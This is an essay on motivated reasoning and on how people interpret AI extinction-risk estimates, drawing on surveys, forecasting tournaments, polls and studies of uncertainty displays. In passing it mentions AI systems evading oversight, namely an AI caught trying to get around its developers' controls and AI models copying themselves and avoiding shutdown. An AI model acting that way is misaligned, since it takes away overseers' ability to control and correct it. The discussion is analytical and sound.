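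Two people can reasonably move in opposite directions on the same evidence only if that evidence also depends on something besides the question at issue, such as who has the white pieces in a chess game. Jern and colleagues prove that if two people agree on how likely each observation is under each answer, and nothing else affects it, they must move in the same direction. They can move apart if a third factor affects the evidence and they have different expectations about it. When the researchers assigned random probabilities to the arrangements that allow this, the two simulated people moved apart in about 5 to 12 percent of cases.

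They then applied the idea to the 1979 death penalty study, in which each student read one study on each side. Suppose Alice is 80 percent sure that the death penalty deters murder, Bob is 80 percent sure that it doesn't, and each thinks most experts disagree with them. Both assume that a study has a 90 percent chance of getting the right answer if the prevailing expert opinion is correct, but only a 50 percent chance if it is wrong, because the researchers' bias then pulls against the truth. Two studies are therefore much more likely to contradict each other if the prevailing opinion is wrong (50 percent) than if it is right (18 percent). So the contradiction makes both Alice and Bob more inclined to think that the experts are mistaken. Alice rises from 80 to 88 percent sure that the death penalty deters murder, and Bob falls from 20 to 12.

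A split panel on AI could have the same effect. Martin may suspect that employers press researchers to play down the danger, while Ruth suspects that the field attracts alarmists. If both think that experts split when their field is biased, the split will strengthen both suspicions.

Jern and colleagues don't claim that the Stanford students reasoned like this, only that the study's results don't rule it out. To test whether people ever reason this way, they gave 417 people recruited online a made-up medical case, with a chart showing how common each of four diseases was. The diseases fell into two classes of two, and one class was clearly more common. Participants judged which class the patient's disease belonged to, then saw two contradictory test results. For some, one test pointed to a common disease in the class they favoured and the other to a rare disease in the other class. A careful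 reasoner would dismiss the second test as an error and become more sure. For others, the rare disease was in the favoured class and the common one in the other, which should have made them less sure.

The researchers first reminded some people that the tests couldn't both be right. Of those who should then have become more certain, 43 percent did, compared with 22 percent of a control group whose tests gave no reason to become more or less certain. Of those who should have become less certain, 63 percent did, compared with 39 percent of the control group. Without the reminder, the pattern was weaker, and people who should have become more certain most often became less certain. The researchers call these results "qualified support" for their account. The diseases were invented and nobody had a stake in the answer, so wishes can't explain why people who should have become more certain responded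 differently from those who should have become less certain.

In an older study that Jern and colleagues discuss, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a real breakdown that engineers had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents became more certain that it wasn't. Someone who expects breakdowns in any plant, and expects a safe plant to contain them, has learned that the containment works, while someone who thinks a safe plant wouldn't break down at all has learned that this one isn't safe. An AI system that its developers caught trying to get around their controls would probably divide readers the same way.

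The defence has a limit, which the philosopher Kevin Dorst sets out in *Rational Polarization*. On standard Bayesian assumptions, your present opinion must equal your best estimate of the opinion you will rationally hold later. If you can predict that new evidence will make you more confident, you should be more confident already. Alice passes this test. Two contradictory studies raise her to 88 percent, but two studies that both found no deterrence would drop her to 54. If Ruth would come away from any list of estimates feeling more sure that AI is safe, she can't appeal to Bayes' rule in this form. (Dorst thinks that predictable polarization can still be rational, but to argue for this he has to give up the standard assumptions.)

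### What most experiments cannot tell apart

Opposed readings can both be sound, so finding them in an experiment is not enough to show motivated reasoning. James Druckman and Mary McGrath made this point about climate change research in 2019. Hutmacher and colleagues follow them in calling the overlap between wishes and prior beliefs a problem of "observational equivalence".

*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticizes two popular kinds of experiment. In one, researchers describe the same method as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they attribute the same information to either the reader's own party or its opponents. Random assignment is supposed to guarantee that only the reader's motivation differs between the groups. But changing the conclusion or the source also changes other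 things that affect reasoning, such as how plausible the reader finds the conclusion, so the researchers can't attribute the result to motivation alone.

The experiment with the invented climate scientist, whose qualifications stayed the same while his conclusion changed, is open to this objection. Suppose a reader is 80 percent sure that a claim is false and has no preference about whether it is. She meets a scientist who she thinks is equally likely to be good, meaning right nine times out of ten, or hopeless, meaning right half the time. If he calls the claim false, she should become 60 percent confident that he is good. If he calls it true, her confidence should fall to 34 percent, even though his CV is the same in both cases.

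In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, Dan Kahan, who led the experiment with the invented scientist, models a truth-seeking reader as someone whose prior belief determines where she starts but not how much weight she gives new evidence. If that weight depends on whether the conclusion suits her political group, she isn't just seeking the truth. This test works when everyone knows how reliable the evidence is. But readers have to judge the reliability of AI experts for themselves, and the calculation about the scientist shows that prior belief can then legitimately affect the weight too.

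Hutmacher and colleagues describe a disagreement about what counts as rational. On one view, people's convictions rest on experience and argument, so it makes sense for them to look harder at evidence that conflicts with those convictions. On the other, the quality of a study's methods does not depend on who reads it. Experiments cannot settle this, because they can show whether people follow Bayes' rule but not whether they should. The first view justifies extra scrutiny only as far as the convictions are well founded. If Martin formed his opinion of AI by following people who already agreed with him, treating that opinion as a neutral starting point will carry the effect of that choice into every new judgment.

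### Swapping the experts

One way to separate trust from motivation is to keep the experts the same and swap their answers. Half of the readers are told that group A puts the risk at 1 percent and group B puts it at 30 percent. The other half are told the reverse. Everyone then gives an overall estimate of the risk.

| Reader | A says 1%, B says 30% | A says 30%, B says 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Gives A nine-tenths of the weight | 3.9% | 27.1% |
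| Gives the low answer nine-tenths of the weight, whoever gave it | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Trusts A, but less when A's answer is high (six-tenths) | 3.9% | 18.4% |

The first column doesn't distinguish these readers, and people reading real AI estimates only ever see one column. In the second column, a reader who consistently trusts the same experts follows them to the other end of the range, while a motivated reader stays at the end she prefers. The third reader is influenced by both trust and motivation, and the size of her shift shows how much each one matters.

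No published experiment seems to have tried this test with AI risk estimates, and the test has a weakness. The objection from Tappin and colleagues applies here too, because a reader who already believes the risk is low has some reason to think less of anyone who says 30 percent. So if a reader stays at the low end, we learn that their trust depends on the answer, but not whether belief or desire is the cause. Testing people like Martin would help a little, since hope can't be the reason if they favour the high answer whoever gives it.

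*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2024) separates motivated bias from the influence of prior beliefs. Participants first gave a figure that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. A source then told them that the truth was higher, or that it was lower. Because participants considered either message equally likely to be true, neither gave them a reason to trust or distrust the source. They still put more trust in messages that suited their politics, on seven topics that included immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws. This is strong evidence that some of the bias is motivated, because prior beliefs can't account for it.

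A swap test for AI could use the same method by asking about something countable, such as the share of a panel that puts the risk above 10 percent. If Ruth guesses 30 percent, one source could tell her that the share is higher and another that it is lower, and the researchers could switch which source gives which answer for half of the readers. Her beliefs would give her no reason to prefer either answer.

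### Facts, hypotheticals and the order of reading

Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, told one group a fact that bore on a political question and asked for their view. They asked another group what their view would be if the fact were true. People who were told the fact changed their views less than people who were asked to suppose it, particularly when it was unfavourable to their side. Someone who wants a particular conclusion has more reason to resist a fact than a supposition. Ruth might sincerely agree to support the licensing law if most experts put the risk above 10 percent, but then find fault with the survey that shows they do.

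Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested for motivated reasoning using the fact that a Bayesian should reach the same belief whatever order the evidence arrives in. They told Americans which party's politicians supported a real ballot proposition, either before or after showing them reasons for and against it. If partisan feeling distorted how people read the reasons, an endorsement from their own party should have counted for more when it came first, but it didn't. Endorsements had more than twice the effect of a reason in favour, though people who think their own party usually backs good policies could rationally respond that way.

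In a second study, the researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Among participants who learned their side only after reading the information, those who argued in favour were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those who argued against. Among those who knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12 percent. Little and Nunnari tentatively conclude that preparing to argue matters more than belonging to a party, and that activists and politicians may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters.

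The first study may have found no partisan bias partly because of its subject matter. *The Fairest Test* argues that people generally defend only attitudes they hold strongly, so an experiment that gives everyone the same issue includes many people who don't care about it. Ballot propositions with supporters in both parties are not especially likely to provoke strong feelings. If Martin has changed careers because of his view of AI, he probably holds it strongly enough to defend it.

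### Have experts changed each other's minds?

The same questions apply to experts and forecasters who argue about AI risk. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, 169 people worked through four stages over four months and could earn money for persuading one another. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few minds changed, even among the most active participants. In *Forecasting Existential Risks*, Karger and colleagues (2023) describe "minimal convergence" after millions of words of debate and call it the most puzzling result for science.

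Lasting disagreement between experts is puzzling because of a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. If two Bayesians start from the same prior beliefs, and each knows the other's current estimate and knows that the other is rational, and knows that the other knows this, and so on, their estimates must be equal. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of the same prior beliefs is especially doubtful in practice. Without it, people can disagree forever without any failure of reasoning. In the tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war, which suggests that participants brought different views of how fragile the world is.

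The format may also have made persuasion harder. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled hastily written notes, a team of mostly anonymous usernames, and feedback that usually took more than a week. Another doubted that comment threads suited such a complex subject. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Little and Nunnari's results also raise the possibility that paying people to persuade each other put them in the frame of mind in which motivated reasoning is most likely.

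The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project, discussing the risk that AI would cause extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilization by 2100. The results came out in 2024, followed by a journal version, Rosenberg and Karger (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The concerned group's estimate fell from 25 percent to 20, and the skeptics' rose from 0.1 percent to 0.12. The concerned group moved 250 times as far in percentage points, but each group changed its own estimate by about a fifth, so even this result can be summarized selectively. The two groups still stayed on opposite sides of any threshold between 1 and 20 percent.

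In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says he thinks the participants largely understood the opposing arguments by the end, and he rejects the idea that they just hadn't engaged with each other. He had hoped the groups disagreed about the next few years, so that events could settle the dispute. But the best short-term question the project found would be expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap by 2030.

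That question was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The skeptics were open to evidence, and said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. But they gave it only about a 1 percent chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, their estimate should drop only to about 0.09 percent.

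Failure to converge therefore doesn't show whether either side was biased. People with different priors can fail to converge without bias, and nobody gave the forecasters a swap test. The 22 were chosen from the two ends of the debate, so they can't show how easily a typical expert would change their mind. Both exercises also ended by mid-2023, before most of the progress that might have changed participants' minds.

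Scholars who debate other subjects don't often change each other's minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* is a survey of researchers who had worked on joint projects with their intellectual opponents. About 34 percent said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said that nobody's had, and 41 percent said that it was complicated. Many felt they had come to understand the disagreement better.

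That also happened with AI. Both groups in the 2023 project gave roughly a 90 percent chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. When the institute asked about the next 1,000 years and widened the outcome to include the loss of half the population along with a large drop in wellbeing, the concerned group put the risk at 40 percent and the skeptics at 30 percent.

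## How are AI risk estimates read in practice?

The forecasters who argued about AI in 2023 spent dozens of hours considering each other's reasons, but most people spend only a few seconds on an AI risk estimate. A journalist, researcher or campaigner has already chosen which number to show them and what to call it. Two survey results have drawn enough comment to show how different writers interpreted the same figure.

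### What became of the 5 percent

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines about the 2023 AI Impacts survey all made some version of the claim that researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The number was right, but the question covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the headlines left out disempowerment. The headlines' wording also suggests a shared opinion, but 5 percent was the median of answers ranging from 0 to 100 percent.

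The article attributes the 5 percent mainly to the questions and the sample. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, many of which he thought came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He objected that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and he argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. His objection is fair for the question on high-level machine intelligence, but the headlines came from a question about "future AI advances", which didn't require that assumption.

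Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it, because its question about extinction didn't specify how or when this would happen, or what the AI could do. But the median estimate was higher when the question named a cause (loss of human control), and unchanged when it set a deadline of 100 years. A questionnaire closer to what van Erven wanted might therefore have produced more frightening headlines.

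Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face criticized the AI Impacts survey's sample because it left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that the people who answer survey invitations are junior or keen to have their voices heard. She may be right on both counts, but it is hard to say which way either would move the median. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Greg Kestin and Nate Soares suggest that people who chose a career in AI may be inclined to think its dangers manageable, which would bias estimates downward.

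Some researchers also pointed to the survey's funders, who support effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Katja Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces against the view that AI will drive people extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than outsiders think. It is reasonable to ask who paid, but AI Impacts published its questions, so readers can judge the wording without guessing at motives.

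The magazine's title goes further than any of the critics do. We can't know that a survey exaggerates a risk without some idea of how large the risk is, and nobody in the article offers a lower figure. The critics argue that we can learn little from the 5 percent figure, and if they are right, it could be too low as easily as too high.

Another misreading is that "only around 5 percent" of researchers are worried. The 5 percent is the median of the researchers' probability estimates, so at least half of them answered 5 percent or more. If 95 percent of them had seen no danger and answered zero, the median would have been zero. The mistake is easy to make because probabilities and shares of people are both written as percentages.

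### What became of the 3 percent

When the University College London survey asked AI researchers what worried them most, only 3 percent named existential risk, a figure that really is a share of people. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting of the 3,718 answers, writes "Our survey suggests not" in reply to the title question of her *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* She calls the result a clear corrective to media hype because so few researchers named existential risk and it missed the top ten concerns.

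The researchers were asked for their greatest worry, so their answers don't show whether they are worried about a particular risk at all. In the same table, 4.5 percent chose bias, 4.0 percent privacy, 3.8 percent inequality and 1.3 percent environmental harm, but the low figure for privacy doesn't mean that the other researchers are unconcerned about it. Even malicious use, the most common answer, was chosen by only 10.6 percent, and many of the rest may also worry about criminals using AI.

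Existential risk's rank in the table also depends on how the answers are grouped. It comes sixteenth, but merging it with alignment and control alone could lift it to fourth, just ahead of jobs. Karanam acknowledges that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story" and mentions the larger group worried about control. She says the answers are valuable for showing how researchers currently see the risks, not for predicting anything, but the title includes none of these qualifications.

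Still, her reading has some merit. One respondent she quotes, from the malicious use category, specifically says they aren't worried about rogue superintelligence. More people complained about hype (5.1 percent) than named existential risk. The answers suggest that most AI researchers don't think of extinction when they think about AI going wrong, but they don't contradict the 5 percent figure.

The two surveys give a rough test of whether a reader is being consistent. Suppose Ruth rejects the AI Impacts result because only 15 percent of the people invited took part, then quotes the 3 percent from University College London. Her objection applies more strongly to that survey, because only about 4 percent of the researchers invited ended up in its analysis. Suppose Martin rejects the 3 percent because it depends on how someone sorted the answers, then quotes the 19 percent mean from the question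 about losing control. That mean depends just as heavily on which version of a question people happened to get. Either objection is reasonable, but Ruth and Martin are being inconsistent if they raise it only against the survey they dislike.

### The panic of September 2026

Surveys rarely reach a mass audience, but an estimate from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic did. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that his post drew over 110 million views on X. Hubinger then backed him publicly, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the odds above 10 percent within a decade and added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

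According to Axios, people who wanted to discount Hubinger's 10 percent estimate explained it in two ways. Some thought he had committed a terrible public relations blunder, and others thought Anthropic was marketing itself through fear, weeks before selling shares to the public. These explanations contradict each other. If it was a blunder, Hubinger said what he thinks against his employer's wishes, which is a reason to take the number as sincere. If it was marketing, the number is inflated. Neither explanation has any bearing on whether 10 percent is a good estimate, and Axios cites no lower estimate from anyone who offered either one.

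Axios set Hubinger's figure beside others to show that his view wasn't new. Geoffrey Hinton had said 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20 percent. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, gave no number but expected superintelligence without better alignment to lead to a permanent loss of control, after which "most people could die".

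The list adequately supports the claim that prominent people in AI have talked like this for years, but it leaves out the lower half of expert opinion. It omits Yann LeCun, who is arguably as influential as Hinton, and the researchers surveyed in 2023, at least half of whom answered 5 percent or less on the main extinction question. A reader who knew only this article would think the range starts at 10 percent.

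The estimates also cover different outcomes and time periods. Hubinger's is for AI killing everyone within ten years. Hinton's is also for extinction, but Axios gives no date for it. Amodei's phrase could cover many outcomes in which most people survive. Listed together, the four estimates look like agreement on a risk between 10 and 25 percent, although Hubinger's is in one respect the most extreme. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050.

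Skeptics could have used that panel figure against him, or quoted the superforecasters' 0.38 percent estimate for extinction by 2100. These estimates were all public, but a reader of the coverage would have needed to know where to look.

According to Axios, the estimates caused such alarm once outsiders noticed them because "10 percent" can be shorthand inside a lab for being enormously unsure about a technology with no precedent, while people outside hear it as they would hear it from Boeing's head of safety before takeoff. This is probably partly right, although Hubinger doesn't seem to be using shorthand when he says "earnestly".

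The aircraft comparison makes almost any estimate terrifying. Even LeCun's figure, if it were as high as one crash in 10,000 flights, would mean around ten crashes a day at the current volume of air traffic. Someone who reasons this way will therefore be frightened by the optimists' estimates as well as the high ones. In this case, the journalist supplied the comparison.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that part of him had resisted thinking about extinction by AI because he feared the moral responsibilities that might follow. He asks whether, if he came to believe in a 30 percent chance of everyone dying within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without trying to do something about it. He compares this avoidance with never having read a book on animal rights because people told him it would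 turn him vegetarian. For the same reason, he put off reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the best-known book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. When he did read it, he finished within a day.

Gowers describes motivated reasoning that let him avoid forming an estimate at all, which isn't quite wishful thinking because he didn't talk himself into a low one. He relied on arguments that he now says would make informed people roll their eyes. This is only one man's account of his own mind, though an unusually candid one. Still, any experiment that makes people read the estimates would miss the motive he describes.

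He also remarks that 30 percent within five years "in some circles is not an extreme position". That must be true of some circles, but they are small. Attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, about as worried a group as anyone has polled, gave a median estimate of 25 percent for the whole period to 2100. People's sense of the normal range depends a good deal on whom they have been talking to.

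### What the public believed already

The panic reached people who were already uneasy about AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June, in which 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. "Don't care" is harsh and repeats the mistake about the 3 percent, since a voter can care about AI and still rank it third.

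Polls during and after the panic found larger shares of worried people, partly because they asked weaker questions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that the public wants to slow development, not stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73 percent said they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, compared with 27 percent when the question was whether extinction is likely. The pollsters, dates and samples also differ, so the wording may not explain the whole gap, but the pattern resembles what happened when researchers asked people what "can" and what "will" happen to the climate.

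The 73 percent combines the 38 percent who were "very" concerned with the 35 percent who were "somewhat" concerned. The pollsters put the combined figure in their headline, but Ruth could just as accurately report that most Americans are not "very" concerned. When the pollsters asked people to choose, 52 percent worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent worried more about AI agents doing harm on their own.

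Whether Democrats and Republicans disagree about AI also depends on the question. Two polls from the weeks of the panic break down results by party: YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and a survey of 2,140 adults described in Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Earlier comparisons come from a June poll by YouGov (2026), a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's summary of an older YouGov survey. A dash marks a figure these sources don't give.

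| Poll | What people said | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIOD, August 2023 | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% | – | 78% |
| YouGov, 29 May to 1 June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June to July 2026 | AI's effect on the US over ten years will be negative | 41% | 46% | 36% |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison, July 2026 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 87% | 84% |
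| YouGov, 18 to 21 September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| Ortutay and Sanders, 24 to 28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | – | About 50% |

People who want AI to be a nonpartisan issue can quote the Wisconsin figures, while those who want it to be a partisan one can quote YouGov's from September. The results differ partly because the questions set different thresholds. Nearly everybody sees some risk, so a threshold of "somewhat" leaves the parties little room to differ, while "very serious" leaves them much more.

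The party gap may also have widened. On whether AI is moving too fast, it was 5 points in early June and about 25 in late September, but different organizations ran the two polls, which could explain some of the change. If the gap did widen, the panic may have contributed, as may President Trump, who had publicly opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. Republicans in the later poll were more likely than Democrats to say that competing with China matters. A Republican and a Democrat could therefore have the same p(doom) and give different answers about speed. Most people in both parties said it was very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

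Democrats have not always been warier of AI than Republicans. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45 percent of Republicans. Partisan views on AI seem to be recent and still changing, whereas researchers studying views on climate change could more or less take partisan differences for granted.

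In the Annenberg survey, views of AI differed far more by how much people used it than by party. Of those who had not used it in the past month, 54 percent expected it to be bad for the country over the next ten years, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. Using AI may reassure people, but people who dislike it also avoid it, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two effects. In the Rutgers survey, 48 percent of daily users still described themselves as worried.

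These polls measure the attitudes people already have when they read a list of expert estimates. None of the questions above asked people for a probability or showed them one. The Quinnipiac poll does bear on how people would read such a list, because 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Distrust alone isn't enough to decide whether to adjust an insider's estimate up or down, which is how one post by Hubinger could be read as both a gaffe and an advertisement.

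### What has been tested

No experiment seems to have shown the same spread of AI risk estimates to people who already disagree about the danger and compared what each side concluded. The cases above show writers drawing opposite conclusions from the same survey, but nobody measured what those writers believed beforehand, and there is no way to see whether a different result would have changed their conclusions.

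The March 2026 Harvard event, whose audience gave such high estimates beforehand, at least surveyed the same people twice. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed the survey both before and after.

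The median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent, while the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median jumped so far because people chose from seven ranges, and the middle answer moved from the 40 to 60 percent range to the next one up. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
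|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved the most and also became more confident in their answers. Martin could cite this as evidence that people grow worried once they hear the arguments properly, and Ruth could reply that the better someone knows the arguments, the less they are moved. But Ruth's reading relies on the two out of ten self-described experts who moved down, and Kestin and Soares rightly call the evidence for a downward trend among experts weak.

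The upward movement among the rest is better supported, but its cause is uncertain because there was no control group. People had just spent an hour with a speaker arguing that AI could kill them, and some may have felt that a higher answer was expected, even anonymously. Five of the seven answer ranges were for 20 percent or more, which may have made high answers seem normal from the start. The median AI researcher's estimate in 2023 would have fallen on the border between the two lowest ranges, labelled "very unlikely or impossible" and "unlikely". Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, though the questions were fixed and the answers anonymous.

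One finding close to the question about Ruth and Martin is that people's estimates before the event did not significantly predict whether those estimates changed. If those who arrived with low estimates had been dismissing whatever Soares said, their estimates should have changed less. But the audience had chosen to come, and 57 percent of them already put the risk at 40 percent or higher, so it probably included few people like Ruth. They also heard one man's case and some objections to it, rather than a set of estimates running from near zero to near certainty.

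Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues at the University of Zurich provide larger and better controlled evidence from three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes the results. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about present harms. Participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

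Each group's headlines pointed one way, so nobody had to decide between conflicting estimates, and the experiments don't show how selectively people would read a range. They are relevant to Van Erven's complaint about the 2023 survey, that vague talk of extinction works as a smokescreen for more urgent problems. These participants, at least, could hold both worries at once. That may not satisfy him, because legislatures and newspapers have limited time to deal with issues, a constraint that people filling in a questionnaire don't face.

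## Which ways of showing uncertainty reduce selective reading?

Most headlines about the 2023 survey of AI researchers gave one figure, 5 percent, so readers had to guess the other answers. A journalist could instead have printed a range, drawn a chart or shown every answer. The ten invented estimates of 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 8, 15, 40 and 90 percent illustrate how much each format leaves Ruth and Martin to guess.

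| Format | What a reader sees | What the reader has to fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | 5% | Whether anyone disagrees, and by how much |
| Bare range | 1% to 90% | Where the experts fall between the ends |
| Range with a best estimate | 5% (range 1% to 90%) | How many experts are near the 5 and how many near the 90 |
| Error bar | A mark at 5% and a bar from 2% to 15% | What the bar covers, and what lies outside it |
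| Density or violin plot | A smooth shape, thickest where answers are most common | How many experts there are, and how much of the shape is smoothing |
| One dot per expert | Ten dots along a line | How unsure each expert is, and why they differ |
| Words | "Most experts think the risk is low, but a few disagree" | Nearly everything, including what counts as low |

Error bars are easy to misread because they have no fixed meaning. The bar in the table covers the middle half of the answers, but other bars cover all of them or show how precisely a survey has measured the average. A large survey can have a tiny bar of this last kind even if its respondents disagree widely. The smooth shape of a violin plot drawn from ten answers would probably suggest that somebody answered 60 percent, when nobody did.

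Researchers can judge a format by whether readers understand it correctly, whether they trust the people who produced it, or whether readers with opposed views agree about what it shows. Most studies measure understanding or trust, but a format can do well on both without bringing readers with opposed views closer to agreement.

### Understanding the display

In *Anchors aweigh*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of showing an inflation forecast on 300 members of the British public and 75 experts. Each person saw five of the six, with made-up data, and earned a bonus for correct answers. The fan chart surrounded the central forecast with shaded bands covering 70 and 90 percent of likely outcomes. The box-and-whisker plot had a box for the middle 50 percent and thin lines extending to 99 percent. The range had a central line and two dotted lines, also at 99 percent. The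 dot plot showed nine forecasters' best guesses, and the speedometer had a needle at the forecast and probabilities printed around the dial. The table gives the public's results.

| Chart | Found the most likely value | Knew that values near the forecast are likelier | Gave the right probability for an interval | Uncertainty they saw (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 80% | 54% | – | 2.2 |
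| Range with central line | 81% | 60% | 17% | 2.7 |
| Box and whisker | 74% | 59% | 42% | 2.6 |
| Fan chart | 79% | 68% | 50% | 2.7 |
| Speedometer | 86% | 65% | 42% | 2.5 |
| One dot per forecaster | 78% | 60% | – | 2.2 |

The dashes mark charts that don't contain the answer. Nearly all the experts noticed that it was missing, but more than three-quarters of the public gave a probability anyway. People fill gaps in a display without realizing it, as Ruth did when she arrived at her triangle.

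The range did little to help people see the shape of the distribution. Even with a line marking the best estimate, four in ten didn't realize that values near the line were more likely than values near the ends, and the improvement over a single line was small enough to be due to chance. The fan chart did better because its shading shows the shape. People also found it easier to read than any other format except the single line, which they liked best although it gave the least information.

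Charts with hard edges and charts with shading seem to lead to different mistakes. In experiments on forecast intervals, people have treated the ends of a range as the boundary between a right forecast and a wrong one, even when the ends could as easily have been drawn elsewhere. An error bar encourages this mistake. With the invented estimates, a reader might conclude that 15 percent is a respectable opinion and 16 percent is not. Shading has no sharp boundary, but values are harder to read off it, and readers can disagree about where it ends. McMahon and colleagues' results fit this pattern only loosely. The box-and-whisker plot did slightly better than the fan chart at showing that uncertainty grows further into the future (74 percent against 68) and worse at showing that central values are more likely. With 300 people, differences of this size could be partly due to chance. The experiment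 didn't include a violin plot, and the fan chart is the most similar chart it tested.

The dot plot most resembles a survey of experts, and on this evidence it looks poor. People saw about as little uncertainty in it as in a single line. McMahon and colleagues count this as a misreading, since nine forecasters can agree with each other and all be wrong. But they asked only about future inflation, and not, for example, how many forecasters expected it to exceed 3 percent, which a dot plot shows well and a fan chart can't show at all. Still, a tight cluster of dots at 5 percent could make that figure look much more certain than it is.

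### Trusting the source

Many scientists worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. The evidence suggests that this depends mostly on whether they express the uncertainty in numbers. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave 1,122 people a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.5 without any uncertainty, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. Trust in the report's writers was the same with the range as without it, and slightly lower with the sentence.

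The sentence doesn't give the size of the uncertainty, and readers seem to imagine that it is large. But a single word such as "estimated" didn't reduce trust, because people didn't notice that it signalled uncertainty.

Another experiment, with about 1,200 people, compared a range alone with a range that included a best estimate. Trust in the number was almost unchanged with "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" but fell by about half a point with "between 17,000 and 215,000". It fell by about the same amount with "116,000 (±99,000)", which gives the same estimate and range as the first version. The plus-or-minus form had no clear effect in a later experiment on migration, so that part of the result may not be reliable.

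When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, people didn't reliably see more uncertainty in the wider ranges. But these ranges were all narrow, and readers would easily notice the difference between 4 to 6 percent and 1 to 90 percent.

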